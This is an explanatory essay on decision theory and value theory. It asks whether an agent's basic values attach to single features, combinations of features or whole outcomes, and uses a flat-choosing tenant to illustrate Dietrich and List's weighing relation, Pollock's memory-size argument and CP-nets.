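# Can a rational agent's basic values attach to features, and how do feature values combine?

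## What does it mean for a basic value to attach to a feature?

People can usually give a reason for preferring one thing to another, and the reason is usually a feature, such as a flat's being quiet or having a garden. Philosophers and decision theorists disagree about whether people's basic values attach to such features. A person may value quiet in its own right, so that the flat is valuable to them because it is quiet. Or their most basic values may concern whole ways of living, and "quiet is good" may be only a rough remark about which ways of living tend to be better. The disagreement spans decision theory, which studies how beliefs and desires should together guide choice, value theory, which studies which things are good, and the philosophy of mind, which studies what it is to want or to like something.

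### Outcomes, features and preferences

An *outcome* is a way things might turn out, specified in enough detail to settle everything the agent cares about. A *feature* is a property that an outcome may have. A tenant choosing a flat might care about only four features: whether it is quiet, is light, has a garden and has a balcony. If each feature is either present or absent, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible outcomes. The colour of the front door does not divide them further, because the tenant does not care about it. Real features often come in levels (a flat can be more or less quiet), and decision analysts call such a feature an attribute.

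Strictly speaking, the tenant values living in a flat, not the flat itself. In the online textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that people who want tea want to drink it, and that a certificate of ownership for a cup locked in a safe would not satisfy them. Similarly, a tenant who values quiet values living somewhere quiet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes a finer dispute among philosophers over whether the things that bear value are properties, states of affairs or facts, but the answer makes little difference here. A *feature value* is the worth an agent gives to the presence of a feature, or to one level of it.

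A *preference ranking* orders outcomes from better to worse but doesn't show how much better one is than another. *Utility* is a number that measures how strongly the agent wants an outcome, all motives taken together. The word can also mean a person's welfare, and Schwarz warns that people often confuse the two meanings. For example, a mother who knowingly accepts hardship for her children's sake gives high utility, in the first sense, to an outcome that may be bad for her.

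Agents often have to choose without knowing which outcome will follow. According to expected utility theory, which Steele and Stefánsson's *Decision Theory* describes as the orthodox account, an agent should then prefer the option with the greatest *expected value*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose the tenant gives a flat by the park a value of 10 if the street stays quiet and 2 if building work starts next door, and the probability of building work is one in four. A flat across town is worth 7 for certain. The park flat has an expected value of 8, so according to the theory the tenant should prefer it.

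Flat by the park: 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8

Flat across town: 1 × 7 = 7

The tenant should take the flat by the park. But changing the 7 to a 9 reverses the answer, even though the three outcomes keep the same order. The calculation therefore can't use an *ordinal measure*, whose numbers represent only order. It needs a *cardinal measure*, in which differences between numbers are also meaningful, as with degrees Celsius (an interval scale), or both differences and ratios are, as with length (a ratio scale). An interval scale is enough for expected value, as Schwarz notes in the chapter on preference in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. We can construct such a scale from an agent's preferences between gambles if those preferences meet certain conditions.

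### Basic and derived values

A *basic value* is one that the agent does not derive from any other value. In Schwarz's examples, someone who wants a hammer to hang a picture has a derived desire, which rests on the desire to hang the picture and the belief that this takes a hammer. Someone who wants a headache to go away usually wants this for its own sake.

The hammer is a means to an end, but values can derive from one another in other ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a person who is woken by a drunken reveller and wants to be civil, and so wants not to yell. Keeping quiet is a case of being civil, not a means of bringing civility about. A tenant who wanted a balcony only as one way of having some outdoor space would hold a derived value of this sort. Most real tenants want quiet partly for the sake of sleep, but the tenant in the example wants each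 of the four features for its own sake, at least as far as the tenant can tell.

A whole can also derive its value from its parts. Its value can then be intrinsic without being basic, although many people treat the two words as synonyms. Philosophers call a thing *intrinsically* good when it is good in itself, and not for the sake of something else it brings about. Heathwood (2015), in *Monism and Pluralism about Value*, gives the example of a good life. Such a life is intrinsically good for the person who lives it, since its goodness does not depend on some further result. But it is good at least partly because of the good things that happen in it, so its value is also derivative. Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, gives a smaller example. For someone whose ultimate goals are to be rich and to be famous, being both is highly desirable, but it is not a third ultimate goal. The tenant's wish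 for a flat that is both quiet and light can have the same structure.

The distinction between basic and other values matters when we add values together. Suppose a whole consists of three independent goods worth 10, 20 and 30. If values add, the whole is worth 60. But each pair of goods is also part of the whole, and the pairs are worth 30, 40 and 50. If we count them too, the total is 180. Anyone who adds values therefore has to say which ones are basic and count only those. Philosophers dispute whether there is a set of basic values for which this works.

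The tenant likes the flat because it is quiet, but this does not prove that quiet has a basic value. Even a value that derives from no other value depends on non-evaluative facts about the thing that has it. An experience, for example, can be good in its own right and still be good because it is pleasant. Similarly, whole outcomes could be the only things with basic value and still have that value because they are quiet, light and so on. For a basic value to attach to a feature, the feature's presence must have a worth of its own, from which the worth of the outcome derives. Heathwood, following William Frankena, draws a similar distinction between the things that are good and what makes them good. On a truly pluralist theory, what makes health good is simply that it is health.

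### A question about minds and a question about value

"What do basic values attach to?" can be a psychological question about the form in which an agent holds its values, such as a weight for each feature or an ordering of complete outcomes. It can also be a question about which things are good. In *Evaluative Cognition*, Pollock gives a theory of how agents compute the values they act on. He addresses the psychological question and explicitly leaves the metaphysics of value to others.

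The two questions can have different answers. Our tenant might go through life with four weights in mind, one for each feature, even if what is good for the tenant depends on the shape of a whole life. Some of the pluralists Heathwood discusses think that a life's getting better over time adds directly to its value. The evidence differs too. How much a brain can store matters a good deal to the psychological question but hardly at all to the question about value. Many people judge that happiness is good in the virtuous and not in the wicked, and that judgement is evidence about value whatever format the mind uses to reach it.

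The two questions are easy to confuse because the same formal tools apply to both. Schwarz states the proposal that values add up so that it covers both personal desire and moral value. This is legitimate, but an argument for the proposal in one domain does not automatically apply in the other. The mathematics of utility also leaves the psychology open. A decision theorist can assign a number to each of the sixteen flats without assuming that the tenant's mind contains sixteen numbers. Schwarz's textbook represents all of an agent's motives with a single utility function and stays neutral on the psychological mechanism behind them, which could be an intricate network of 23 separate factors.

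### Three possible answers

On the first answer, basic value attaches to single features. Quiet and light each have a value, and the value of a flat comes from the values of the features it offers. Schwarz defends a version in which the value of a complete outcome is the sum of the values of its features. On that version, four stored numbers, one per feature, are enough to calculate the values of all sixteen flats.

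The stored values must give more than a ranking of the features. Suppose we know only that the tenant values quiet most, then light, then a garden, then a balcony. This doesn't tell us whether a quiet flat with a balcony is better than a light flat with a garden. If the values are 6, 3, 2 and 1 and we add them, the quiet flat wins by 7 to 5. If they are 5, 4, 3 and 1, it loses by 6 to 7, though the ranking is the same. So the single-feature answer needs a common measure that applies to quiet and gardens alike. It also needs an *aggregation rule*, which computes the value of a combination from the stored values, because a list of separate values does not by itself fix what any two of them are worth together. Addition is the obvious candidate. A tenant could avoid the common measure by comparing flats on quiet first, then using light only to break ties, and so on down the list. That is still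 an aggregation rule, but under it no amount of light or garden could make up for noise.

On the second answer, basic value attaches to sets of features taken together. A tenant may value a garden in a quiet street a great deal and a garden beside a motorway hardly at all, in which case the tenant seems to value "quiet with a garden". Dietrich and List (2013) develop such a theory in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*. They start from the considerations that motivate an agent, which can be understood as properties of the alternatives. A "weighing relation" ranks combinations of these considerations, so that having enough food and being healthy might rank above having neither. The agent prefers one alternative to another exactly when the combination true of the first ranks higher than the combination true of the second. Since the ranking applies to combinations directly, the agent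 needs no unit for single features and no rule for building a combination out of its members. An agent that valued only some small sets, such as quiet with a garden and light with a balcony, would still need a way to combine the two values when a flat offered all four features.

In Dietrich and List's theory, the features that motivate an agent can also change. Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, identifies this flexibility as the new element in an otherwise familiar approach, in which preferences attach to lists of attributes. If gardens do not motivate the tenant in winter, then until spring the tenant will rank two flats equally if they differ only in their gardens. But if the set of motivating features always includes everything the tenant cares about, the theory barely differs from one in which the tenant values whole outcomes, because a full list of the four features, each marked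 present or absent, is itself one of the sixteen outcomes.

The remaining answer is that basic value attaches to whole outcomes and that feature values are summaries. Dietrich and List describe this as the standard picture in rational choice theory and want to replace it. In this picture, the agent has fundamental preferences over fully specified outcomes, which do not change with its beliefs. Its preferences between uncertain prospects derive from these fundamental preferences and change as its beliefs change.

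A feature's value can be a summary of the values of outcomes, as it is under a rule due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. The rule takes the average value of the outcomes that have the feature, weighting each by its probability given that the feature is present. Suppose, leaving aside gardens and balconies, that the tenant gives 9 to a flat that is quiet and light and 4 to one that is quiet and dark, and expects four out of five quiet flats to be dark. The value of quiet is then 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. If the tenant learns that half of the quiet flats are light, the value of quiet rises to 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.5, even though the tenant values each outcome the same as before.

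A feature value in the single-feature sense does not change with the agent's beliefs in this way. Schwarz gives an example in the separability chapter of *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. The news that you will rent a 200-square-metre flat might be unwelcome, because the size suggests a high rent and a poor location. But the size may still count heavily in the flat's favour when rent and location are held fixed. So "the value of quiet" can refer to two quantities, only one of which depends on the agent's beliefs.

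An agent's values for whole outcomes also can't always be obtained by adding up fixed values for their features. In another of Schwarz's examples, an agent cares only about being free from pain and being admired. The agent assigns a value of 5 to being admired and free from pain, 1 to being admired and in pain, 0 to being neither admired nor in pain, and −5 to being in pain and not admired. Freedom from pain therefore adds 4 when the agent is admired and 5 when it is not, so its contribution is not a fixed number. Schwarz accepts that, if all else fails, we can assign basic value only to the complete combination of features, but adds that most systems of value are not like this.

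An agent whose basic values attach to whole outcomes doesn't need to combine the values of features. When the tenant knows what each flat is like, they only have to pick the one that ranks higher, which takes no exchange rate between light and quiet and no aggregation rule. Under uncertainty the agent does need a cardinal measure, but it measures whole outcomes, so single features still need no values of their own. However, the ranking needs a separate place for every combination of features the agent can tell apart and cares about. If each feature is either present or absent, that means 16 places for four features and 1,024 for ten.

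## Can preferences between outcomes be derived from the features an agent cares about?

Decision theorists usually begin with an agent's preferences between whole outcomes and do not ask where those preferences come from. An economist modelling our tenant would take the ranking of the sixteen flats as given and use it to predict what the tenant will do when rents or probabilities change.

The philosopher Philip Pettit (1991), in *Decision Theory and Folk Psychology*, objected that people want prospects for the properties those prospects have. As Thoma (2021) reports the claim in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, an agent's attitudes to properties fully explain its attitudes to detailed outcomes. Pettit calls this a "platitude of desiderative structure", an obvious truth about how desires fit together. If Pettit is right, the tenant's ranking of the flats results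 from the tenant's attitudes to quiet, light and the flats' other properties.

Pettit (2006), in *Preference, deliberation and satisfaction*, adds that people deciding what to do should not normally focus on what will most satisfy their preferences. A tenant who can't choose between two flats is not helped much by being told to take whichever one they prefer, because they have to look at the flats again to decide.

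Pettit's claim leaves open whether attitudes to properties are attitudes to single properties or to several at once, and it includes no rule for deriving a ranking of flats from those attitudes.

### From salient properties to preferences

Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from*, supply such a rule with their weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties. In their model, a property is something an alternative either has or lacks, and at any time the agent focuses on only some properties. They call these properties "motivationally salient" and the set of them, M, the agent's motivational state.

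An agent can therefore have a different preference ranking in each motivational state. What stays fixed is the weighing relation, which produces the preferences in every state M:

The agent weakly prefers x to y in state M if and only if {properties in M that x has} ≥ {properties in M that y has}

Here "weakly prefers" means "prefers or is indifferent", and "≥" means "ranks at least as high in the weighing relation as".

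Suppose the tenant, leaving gardens aside, ranks the eight combinations of quiet, light and balcony like this, from best to worst:

quiet + light + balcony > quiet + light > light + balcony > quiet > quiet + balcony > light > nothing > balcony

This tenant likes a sunny balcony but dislikes a dark one, because it only adds sweeping. Three flats are available, and at first only quiet and light are salient.

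| Flat | What it has | Salient features at first | Salient features once "balcony" is salient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courtyard, ground floor | quiet | quiet | quiet |
| Courtyard, upper floor | quiet, balcony | quiet | quiet, balcony |
| High street | light, balcony | light | light, balcony |

At first the tenant prefers the ground-floor courtyard flat to the high-street flat, because "quiet" ranks above "light". Then the tenant spends an evening on a friend's balcony, and balconies become salient. The comparison is now between "quiet" and "light + balcony", and the second ranks higher, so the preference reverses. Only the tenant's focus has changed, since the tenant knew all along that the high-street flat had a balcony, and the weighing relation is the same as before.

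### The two axioms and the theorem

Dietrich and List show that a weighing relation must exist if the agent's preferences meet two conditions.

According to Axiom 1, the agent is indifferent between two alternatives that have the same salient properties. Before the evening on the balcony, the tenant is indifferent between the two courtyard flats.

Under Axiom 2, the agent's preference between two alternatives stays the same when more properties become salient, provided neither alternative has any of the added properties. For example, when balconies become salient, the tenant's preference between a quiet flat and a light flat must not change if neither has a balcony.

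Axiom 2 does not cover properties that both alternatives have. The upper courtyard flat and the high-street flat both have balconies, yet the tenant's preference switches from the quiet one to the light one when balconies become salient. A stronger condition, Axiom 3, forbids this by requiring that newly salient properties not change a preference between two alternatives that do not differ in them. Dietrich and List generally defend only the weaker condition, because they want to allow for cases where the effect of one property depends on which others are salient.

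Even the weaker condition seems to have counterexamples. *A reason-based theory of rational choice* discusses a man who prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant, neither of which serves wine. When he starts to care whether dinner comes with Bordeaux, his attitude to food also becomes more sophisticated, and he comes to prefer the vegan restaurant. Dietrich and List reply that a second property, such as "the food is sophisticated", must have become salient along with the wine. That is plausible here, but a defender of the condition could give the same reply to almost any counterexample, so the condition is hard to test without an independent way to tell which properties are salient.

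The theorem also assumes that whenever two motivational states are possible for the agent, the state containing only the properties they share is possible too. Given this assumption, the agent's preferences across all states satisfy Axioms 1 and 2 if and only if a single weighing relation generates them all.

To sketch the proof, suppose that in one state the tenant prefers a flat whose only salient feature is quiet to a flat whose only salient feature is light. In another state, the tenant compares a different pair of flats that fit the same two descriptions. We need to show that the tenant again prefers the quiet flat.

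1. Take the state that contains only the properties salient in both of the original states. It includes quiet and light.
2. Moving from either original state to this shared one removes only properties that the flats in question lack. By Axiom 2, neither preference changes.
3. In the shared state, the two quiet flats have the same salient properties, and so do the two light flats. By Axiom 1, the tenant is indifferent between the two quiet flats and between the two light ones.
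4. The tenant must therefore have the same preference in both comparisons.

So "quiet" ranks above "light" whatever else is salient, and the same argument works for any two combinations.

The result fails without the assumption about shared states. Dietrich and List describe an agent who can focus on properties P and Q, on P and R, or on all three, but never on P alone. The agent prefers having P to having none of these properties when focusing on P and Q, but has the opposite preference when focusing on P and R. These preferences satisfy both axioms, but no single weighing relation fits them.

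### A ranking of sets, without values for single features

The theorem shows that preferences between outcomes can derive from the properties the outcomes have, but not that any single property has a value of its own. In the tenant's weighing relation, a balcony makes a light flat better and a dark flat worse. "Balcony" alone ranks at the bottom, but that position reflects only how the tenant regards a flat that has a balcony and is neither quiet nor light. The model therefore belongs with the second answer, on which basic value attaches to sets of features.

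Dietrich and List prove that, if every subset of a possible motivational state is itself possible, an agent satisfies Axioms 1 and 3 exactly when some separable weighing relation represents the agent's preferences. Under a separable relation, adding the same further properties to two combinations never changes which of them ranks higher. They point out that separability is needed to say without qualification that a property counts in favour of whatever has it.

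But separability doesn't determine how much a property counts. In one of Dietrich and List's examples, an agent cares whether health care is available to everyone and whether it is cheap for the agent. The agent ranks having both first, then universal care alone, then cheap care alone, then neither. They show that adding weights of 2 for universal care and 1 for cheap care reproduces this ranking, but weights of 100 and 1 would too. Because the ranking is ordinal, it can't by itself settle a choice between gambles. Dietrich and List deal with uncertain prospects in a separate extension of the theory.

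The weighing relation can even be cyclic. Dietrich and List imagine a market with three cars, each of which has exactly two of the properties fast, big and environmentally friendly. An agent's preferences between the cars can be orderly in every motivational state while the weighing relation ranks "fast" above "big", "big" above "environmentally friendly", and "environmentally friendly" above "fast". The cycle never appears in a single ranking of the cars because each car has two of the properties, so even when all three are salient, the agent never compares the three single properties at once. If the market also included cars with just one of the properties, the agent would have to rank them all together and the cycle would disappear. In general, the weighing relation can always be an ordering if, for every possible combination of properties, some alternative has exactly that combination.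 When the relation is cyclic, we can't read it as a scale of better and worse.

Under stronger conditions, single features do acquire values that add up. Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, replace yes-or-no properties with dimensions that vary continuously, as rent and floor area do. At least three of the dimensions must matter to the agent, in the sense that each would give rise to some preference if it alone were salient. The agent's preferences must also be continuous, which excludes a tenant who uses light only to break ties in quiet. Axiom 1 stays much as before, and the other axiom now requires, roughly, that making a dimension salient changes a preference only between alternatives that differ on it. The utility of an alternative is then the sum of its values on the salient dimensions:

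u(x) = the sum of v_j(x_j) over all salient dimensions j

Here x_j is the position of x on dimension j, and v_j(x_j) is the value the agent gives to that position. This is a version of the first answer, in which single features have values and those values are added. But our tenant does not meet its conditions, because the tenant's preference between two flats with balconies changes when balconies become salient.

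The difference between the two answers affects what we can predict. Dietrich and List (2016) argue in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* that a ranking of options inferred from past choices helps little when the agent meets a new option, whereas properties can recur in new combinations. If we know how the tenant ranks "quiet + light" against "light + balcony", we can predict their choice between two flats with those features, even if they have never seen either flat. But if the weighing relation can be as irregular as the tenant's, we can infer much less from past choices about a new combination. Someone who has only seen the tenant pay extra for sunny balconies would wrongly expect them to pay extra for a dark one.

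### What makes a property count as salient?

Schwarz accepts the general idea that preferences depend on combinations of properties, as in multi-attribute utility theory, which decision analysts use to evaluate options by their attributes. *Dietrich and List on reasons* criticizes the claim that the salient properties, which Schwarz calls "selected", are the agent's reasons.

Suppose you choose coffee over peppermint tea because you prefer the taste, and the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. A model in which the only selected property is the colour of the cup predicts your choice just as well, even though the colour isn't one of your reasons. Schwarz says that Dietrich and List give no informative account of what makes a property selected. They could define a selected property as one that is a reason for the agent's preference, but then they could not use selected properties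 to explain reasons.

Dietrich and List discuss what might make a property motivating. The agent might only need to have a concept of it, might need to understand vividly what it involves (a policy maker may fail to understand what a war is like), or might need to pay attention to it. They leave the choice between these accounts to psychology. If selection just means being a reason, as in the definition Schwarz suggests, it is unclear why attention would matter.

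More observations would help with the cup example. If you still choose coffee when it comes in the blue cup, colour can't explain both choices, unless colour was salient in the first and taste in the second. Dietrich and List's 2016 version limits such switches by requiring the same properties to be salient in any two situations that share all their "context properties", which are features of the situation rather than of any one option, such as background music. But swapping the cups could itself count as a change of context, so this requirement makes the colour explanation awkward without ruling it out.

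The model can still make testable predictions if we add a psychological assumption. For example, suppose no more than three properties are ever salient at once. An agent can then sort alternatives into at most eight levels, one for each combination of the three properties being present or absent. A tenant who ranked all sixteen flats without ties would show that either the assumption or the model is wrong.

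Schwarz's other objection is that many reasons for acting are not things the agent values. Rain is a good reason to carry an umbrella, but you probably don't value rain. You value staying dry and warm, and the rain matters because it makes the umbrella useful for that. Once we describe the outcomes in enough detail to include being dry or wet, the rain adds nothing to the case for the outcome in which you carry the umbrella. Similarly, the tenant might give double glazing as a reason for taking a flat while caring only about the quiet. According to Schwarz, Dietrich and List's model covers only reasons like the quiet, which the agent values.

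This objection limits the model as a general theory of reasons. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that preferences between outcomes derive from features, because that claim depends only on the features the agent values. It also means we can't find someone's basic values just by asking for their reasons.

### Is the ranking of outcomes itself the basic judgement?

A decision theorist can agree that the tenant thinks about quiet and balconies and still treat preferences between outcomes as basic. Thoma reports that the philosopher Daniel Hausman understands a preference as a "total comparative evaluation". On this view, a tenant who prefers one flat to another judges it better after taking every relevant consideration into account. The tenant considers the flats' features in order to reach a final judgement, which is the ranking of the flats.

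This reply exposes a gap in the argument from reasons to feature values, because an agent can consider features without calculating from values already attached to them. The tenant can consider the balcony while forming a judgement about the flat without having any stored value for balconies, or for balconies combined with light.

The tenant's reversal is harder for the preference-first view to explain, because the tenant's judgement changed although the flats did not. A defender could say that the tenant has fixed preferences over more finely described outcomes and has learned something about which of those outcomes the high-street flat would lead to. Dietrich and List doubt that this works in general. Learning rules possibilities out, so it can't easily explain a person who switches back and forth between two preferences as the situation changes. It also fits badly with someone fighting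 an alcohol addiction who prefers not to drink but stays out of a bar because they expect their preferences, not just their information, to change once they are inside and tempted by wine. An agent would also need a great many fixed preferences to cover outcomes described that finely, which Dietrich and List consider psychologically implausible.

Dietrich and List find another way of keeping preferences fixed more promising. We can treat the real objects of preference as the alternatives as the agent perceives them, each a set of salient properties. The weighing relation is then a stable preference ranking of perceived alternatives. The mathematics is the same on either reading, and they say that we may need psychology to choose between the two. So their theorem alone can't refute the view that a ranking of outcomes is basic, as long as the outcomes are understood as the agent sees them.

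Thoma objects to Hausman's view on psychological grounds. Someone half asleep makes coffee because they like the taste, but would have made tea to keep calm if they had an important meeting that day. To represent these choices as consistent, a decision theorist has to describe the outcomes in detail, for instance as drinking coffee on a morning with no meeting and no need to hurry. Thoma argues that the sleepy person never formed an attitude to anything so specific. They liked coffee, and no other consideration stopped them from making it. Their choices could still be consistent over time, because people may learn or evolve consistent habits without weighing every consideration.

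Detailed preferences also explain choices poorly. If a child swaps one picture card for another and says "because I preferred it", we still don't know what the child liked about the card. Thoma concludes that the preferences in decision theory are best understood as descriptions of what people choose, and that we can sometimes use them to infer the more general likes and dislikes that explain the choice.

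If Thoma is right, a ranking of outcomes can usefully summarize someone's choices even if outcomes are not what they basically value. But her view is weaker than Pettit's, which is that attitudes to properties fully explain attitudes to detailed outcomes. Thoma holds that, where people form attitudes to detailed outcomes, their more general attitudes explain these at least in part. If the explanation is only partial, some of the tenant's liking for a flat could be a response to the flat as a whole.

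Hausman's account also requires a lot of the agent. Even sixteen flats form 120 pairs, and a complete ranking must cover every pair. Hausman acknowledges that forming complete preferences would be a "remarkable intellectual achievement".

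## Could a finite agent store its values as a ranking of whole outcomes?

A ranking of the sixteen flats would fit on a card, but its length doubles with each additional yes-or-no feature the tenant cares about. The philosopher John Pollock argues that, because of this growth, no agent in a complex environment could use a preference ranking as its fundamental record of what it values.

Pollock accepts that people have preferences and can notice them by introspection. He also accepts that a suitable ranking that includes gambles determines a cardinal measure, as Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage independently proved. But their theorem shows only that the measure exists, and an agent needs access to the values to calculate expected values. Pollock therefore asks whether an agent could store a ranking and calculate cardinal values from it when it had to choose.

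### Pollock's argument

Suppose 300 variables, each with two possible values, are enough to describe the world. Pollock thinks the real number is much higher and that many of the variables are continuous. Even with 300, there are 2^300 possible states, or about 2 × 10^90. The universe contains an estimated 10^78 elementary particles, so an agent that gave each state its own place in a ranking would need about two trillion places for every particle.

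The ranking Pollock has in mind also covers partial descriptions, such as "living somewhere quiet", because an agent's goals are usually partial. He calls these descriptions situation-types. Including them makes the ranking even longer.

Leaving out every description that has no value, positive or negative, would barely shorten the ranking, even though agents are indifferent to most things. If the tenant values quiet, the ranking must include both "quiet" and "quiet with a blue front door", because a quiet flat is worth having whatever the colour of its door. In general, a combination that contains a valued feature has a value too, unless the other features cancel it. Pollock's figures fit a case in which 30 of the 300 variables matter to the agent. By his count, the agent could then leave out only a fraction 2^−60 of all descriptions, which is less than one in 10^18.

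A default rule shortens the ranking much more. The agent leaves out "quiet with a blue front door" and, when it comes across such a flat, gives it the same place as "quiet". It makes a separate entry only if the colour of the door changes the value. Variables that don't matter then take up no space, but the agent still needs entries for combinations of those that do, because the places of "quiet" and "light" don't determine the place of "quiet and light". Pollock counts 2^60 entries for 30 such variables. For 150, which he considers a low estimate for a human being, the count is 2^300.

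A cardinal measure reduces what the agent must store because it lets the agent add values. Numbers alone wouldn't help, since an agent that stored one for every valued combination would need as many entries as the ranking. With addition, the agent can assume that "quiet and light" is worth the value of quiet plus the value of light, and store a number for the pair only if the sum is wrong. For example, Pollock points out that vanilla ice cream is worth much less to someone who has just eaten a dill pickle, so the agent would store a separate value for that combination. Pollock calls the reduction "the difference between the trivial and the impossible". With 150 variables, the agent needs about 300 entries, one for each value of each variable, plus the exceptions.

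An agent with only a ranking can't use this default, because places in a ranking can't be added together. For example, the tenant's ranking of the four single features didn't determine which of two pairs of features was better.

Pollock adds that continuous variables would make the ranking infinite, whereas a store of numbers could include a formula that gives the value for any level of the variable. This point is less persuasive, because a rule such as "a shorter walk to the station is better" also ranks infinitely many levels, without assigning numbers to their values.

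### Checking the arithmetic

Pollock's totals are too high because they include impossible combinations. He treats the two values of a variable, such as "quiet" and "noisy", as separate items and counts every set of items, including sets that contain both. The tenant's four features give eight items and therefore 2^8 = 256 sets. Only 3^4 = 81 of these are consistent, because each feature can be present, absent or unmentioned. A ranking of whole outcomes alone is shorter still.

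| Two-valued features that matter | Whole outcomes | Consistent partial descriptions | Pollock's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2^4 = 16 | 3^4 = 81 | 2^8 = 256 |
| 30 | 2^30 ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 | 3^30 ≈ 2 × 10^14 | 2^60 ≈ 1.15 × 10^18 |
| 150 | 2^150 ≈ 1.4 × 10^45 | 3^150 ≈ 4 × 10^71 | 2^300 ≈ 2 × 10^90 |

Some of Pollock's printed figures are also wrong. He gives 2^60 as about 8 × 10^19, which is roughly seventy times too large, and his decimal for 2^−60 should be about 8.7 × 10^−19. He writes of 30 valued items, but his exponents require 60, the number that 30 two-valued variables would give.

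The conclusion still holds for 150 features. Pollock's comparison with the number of particles in the universe fails, because the corrected count of partial descriptions, 4 × 10^71, is smaller. But he also cites an estimate by Landauer (1986) that the human brain stores around 10^9 bits, which the corrected count exceeds by more than sixty orders of magnitude. Even a ranking of whole outcomes alone would need about 10^45 places.

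The case of 30 features is less clear. Specifying one ordering of N outcomes takes log2(N!) bits. For the 2^30 outcomes that 30 features allow, this is about 3 × 10^10 bits, or thirty times Landauer's 1986 estimate, which is rough and could easily be wrong by that much. With 25 features, the ranking would take about 8 × 10^8 bits, which would fit but fill most of the brain's memory. Pollock's argument against a ranking of whole outcomes therefore requires that people care about many more than 25 features. He gives no evidence for his figure of 150, but 25 seems low for someone with opinions about food, work, friends and politics.

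### Are preferences or desires fundamental?

In Pollock's store, quiet has a value of its own, much as a person can desire quiet without comparing it with anything, whereas a preference always compares two things. Armin Schulz's *Preferences vs. Desires* (2015) asks whether desires or preferences are fundamental to human motivation. Schulz argues that computational efficiency can't settle the question, and he thinks the structure of rational choice theory can't either. He tentatively favours preferences because they make it easier to explain certain patterns in people's actual decisions.

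A general counting argument supports Schulz's point about efficiency. A memory of k bits has only 2^k different states, so k must be at least log2(N!) for every possible ranking of N outcomes to have its own state, whether or not the format is numerical. As *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (2018) points out, no model can compactly represent every possible preference relation over combinations of features, so a compact format works only for preferences that follow some pattern.

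Pollock's store relies on such a pattern too. It is compact only if the values of most combinations are close to what the agent would calculate from its other entries, an assumption Pollock acknowledges. An agent with completely irregular values would have to store so many exceptions that the store would be as long as a ranking. But the store can remain manageable even with a lot of irregularity. If all 150 variables matter and every pair interacts, so that each pair needs a separate entry for each of its four combinations, the total is about 45,000 entries. If every group of three interacts as well, the total is about 4.5 million, still tiny compared with 2^150. The number becomes unmanageable only if large groups of features interact in ways that the agent can't work out from smaller groups.

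An agent can also store fewer comparisons if its ranking follows a pattern. A tenant who uses each feature only to break ties in the features before it has to remember only the order of the features and which value of each is better. Few people would want to follow this rule, but with 150 two-valued features it is enough to rank all 2^150 outcomes. So Pollock goes too far when he says that an agent can't work out the position of a combination from the positions of its parts. He is right only that the agent can't do it by addition.

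Choices could in principle provide evidence about which kind of state is fundamental. Suppose the tenant chooses flat A over flat B, B over C, and C over A. This could not happen if the tenant had one fixed number for each flat and always chose the higher, because if A's number is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, A's is higher than C's. If the tenant instead stored a separate comparison for each pair, the comparisons could form a cycle. But a cycle could also arise because the tenant made a mistake or paid attention to different features in different pairs.

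Even if Schulz is right that preferences are fundamental, they could compare levels of a single feature, as when someone prefers quiet to noise, rather than whole outcomes. Pollock's objection to storing a ranking of whole outcomes would still apply, but his proposal to store a number for each feature would not follow.

Philosophers also use the word "preference" in different ways. Animals need food, water and rest, and every way of getting them has different drawbacks and dangers. In *The Descent of Preferences*, Spurrett (2018) argues that an animal can often choose more efficiently if it represents the expected values of its options. He calls these representations "preferences". They are not places in a ranking, so his argument is compatible with Pollock's.

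Spurrett also notes that an animal's preferences can be incomplete. It might have detailed preferences about what to eat, but switch between foraging and other activities without using preferences at all. This suggests that an agent could also save space by storing comparisons only for outcomes it has already come across. Its list would be short, but it would not help with a new combination of familiar features.

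### Storing comparisons between features

Computer scientists have developed a compact format for preferences that uses no cardinal values and does apply to new combinations. In *CP-nets*, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004) describe "conditional preference networks", which consist of preferences that hold other things being equal. They quote an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table was better than a square one for their living room. He meant that a round table was better than a square one of much the same height, wood and price, not that any round table was better than any square one.

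To build a CP-net, we ask the agent which other features affect its preference about each feature. These other features are the feature's "parents". We then record what the agent prefers for every combination of the parents. For the tenant who likes a sunny balcony but not a dark one, and who for now is ignoring gardens, four statements are enough:

- Quiet is better than noisy.
- Light is better than dark.
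- In a light flat, a balcony is better than no balcony.
- In a dark flat, no balcony is better than a balcony.

Light is the only parent of "balcony", and the other two features have no parents. Each statement compares flats that differ in just one feature.

To compare flats that differ in several features, we try to turn one into the other by changing one feature at a time, where each change is an improvement according to one of the statements. For example, we can start with a noisy, dark flat with a balcony, remove the balcony, then make the flat light, then make it quiet. So a quiet, light flat without a balcony is better than the flat we started with. Boutilier and colleagues prove that, as long as no feature depends on itself through a chain of parents, this method finds every preference that follows from the statements. If no such series of improvements leads from one flat to another,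 some complete ranking that fits all the statements places the second flat below the first.

The eight possible flats form 28 pairs, and the four statements settle 22 of them. If we hold noise fixed, they put the combinations of light and balcony in a complete order:

light with a balcony > light without one > dark without one > dark with one

They also make every quiet flat better than the noisy flat that is otherwise the same. This leaves six pairs undecided.

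| Quiet flat | Noisy flats that the statements can't compare it with |
|---|---|
| light, no balcony | light with a balcony |
| dark, no balcony | light with a balcony; light, no balcony |
| dark with a balcony | light with a balcony; light, no balcony; dark, no balcony |

In each undecided pair, the quiet flat is worse in some other respect, and the statements don't determine how much the tenant would give up for quiet. The tenant's full ranking, from the discussion of Dietrich and List's theory, settles all six pairs, but it is only one of fourteen full rankings that fit the four statements.

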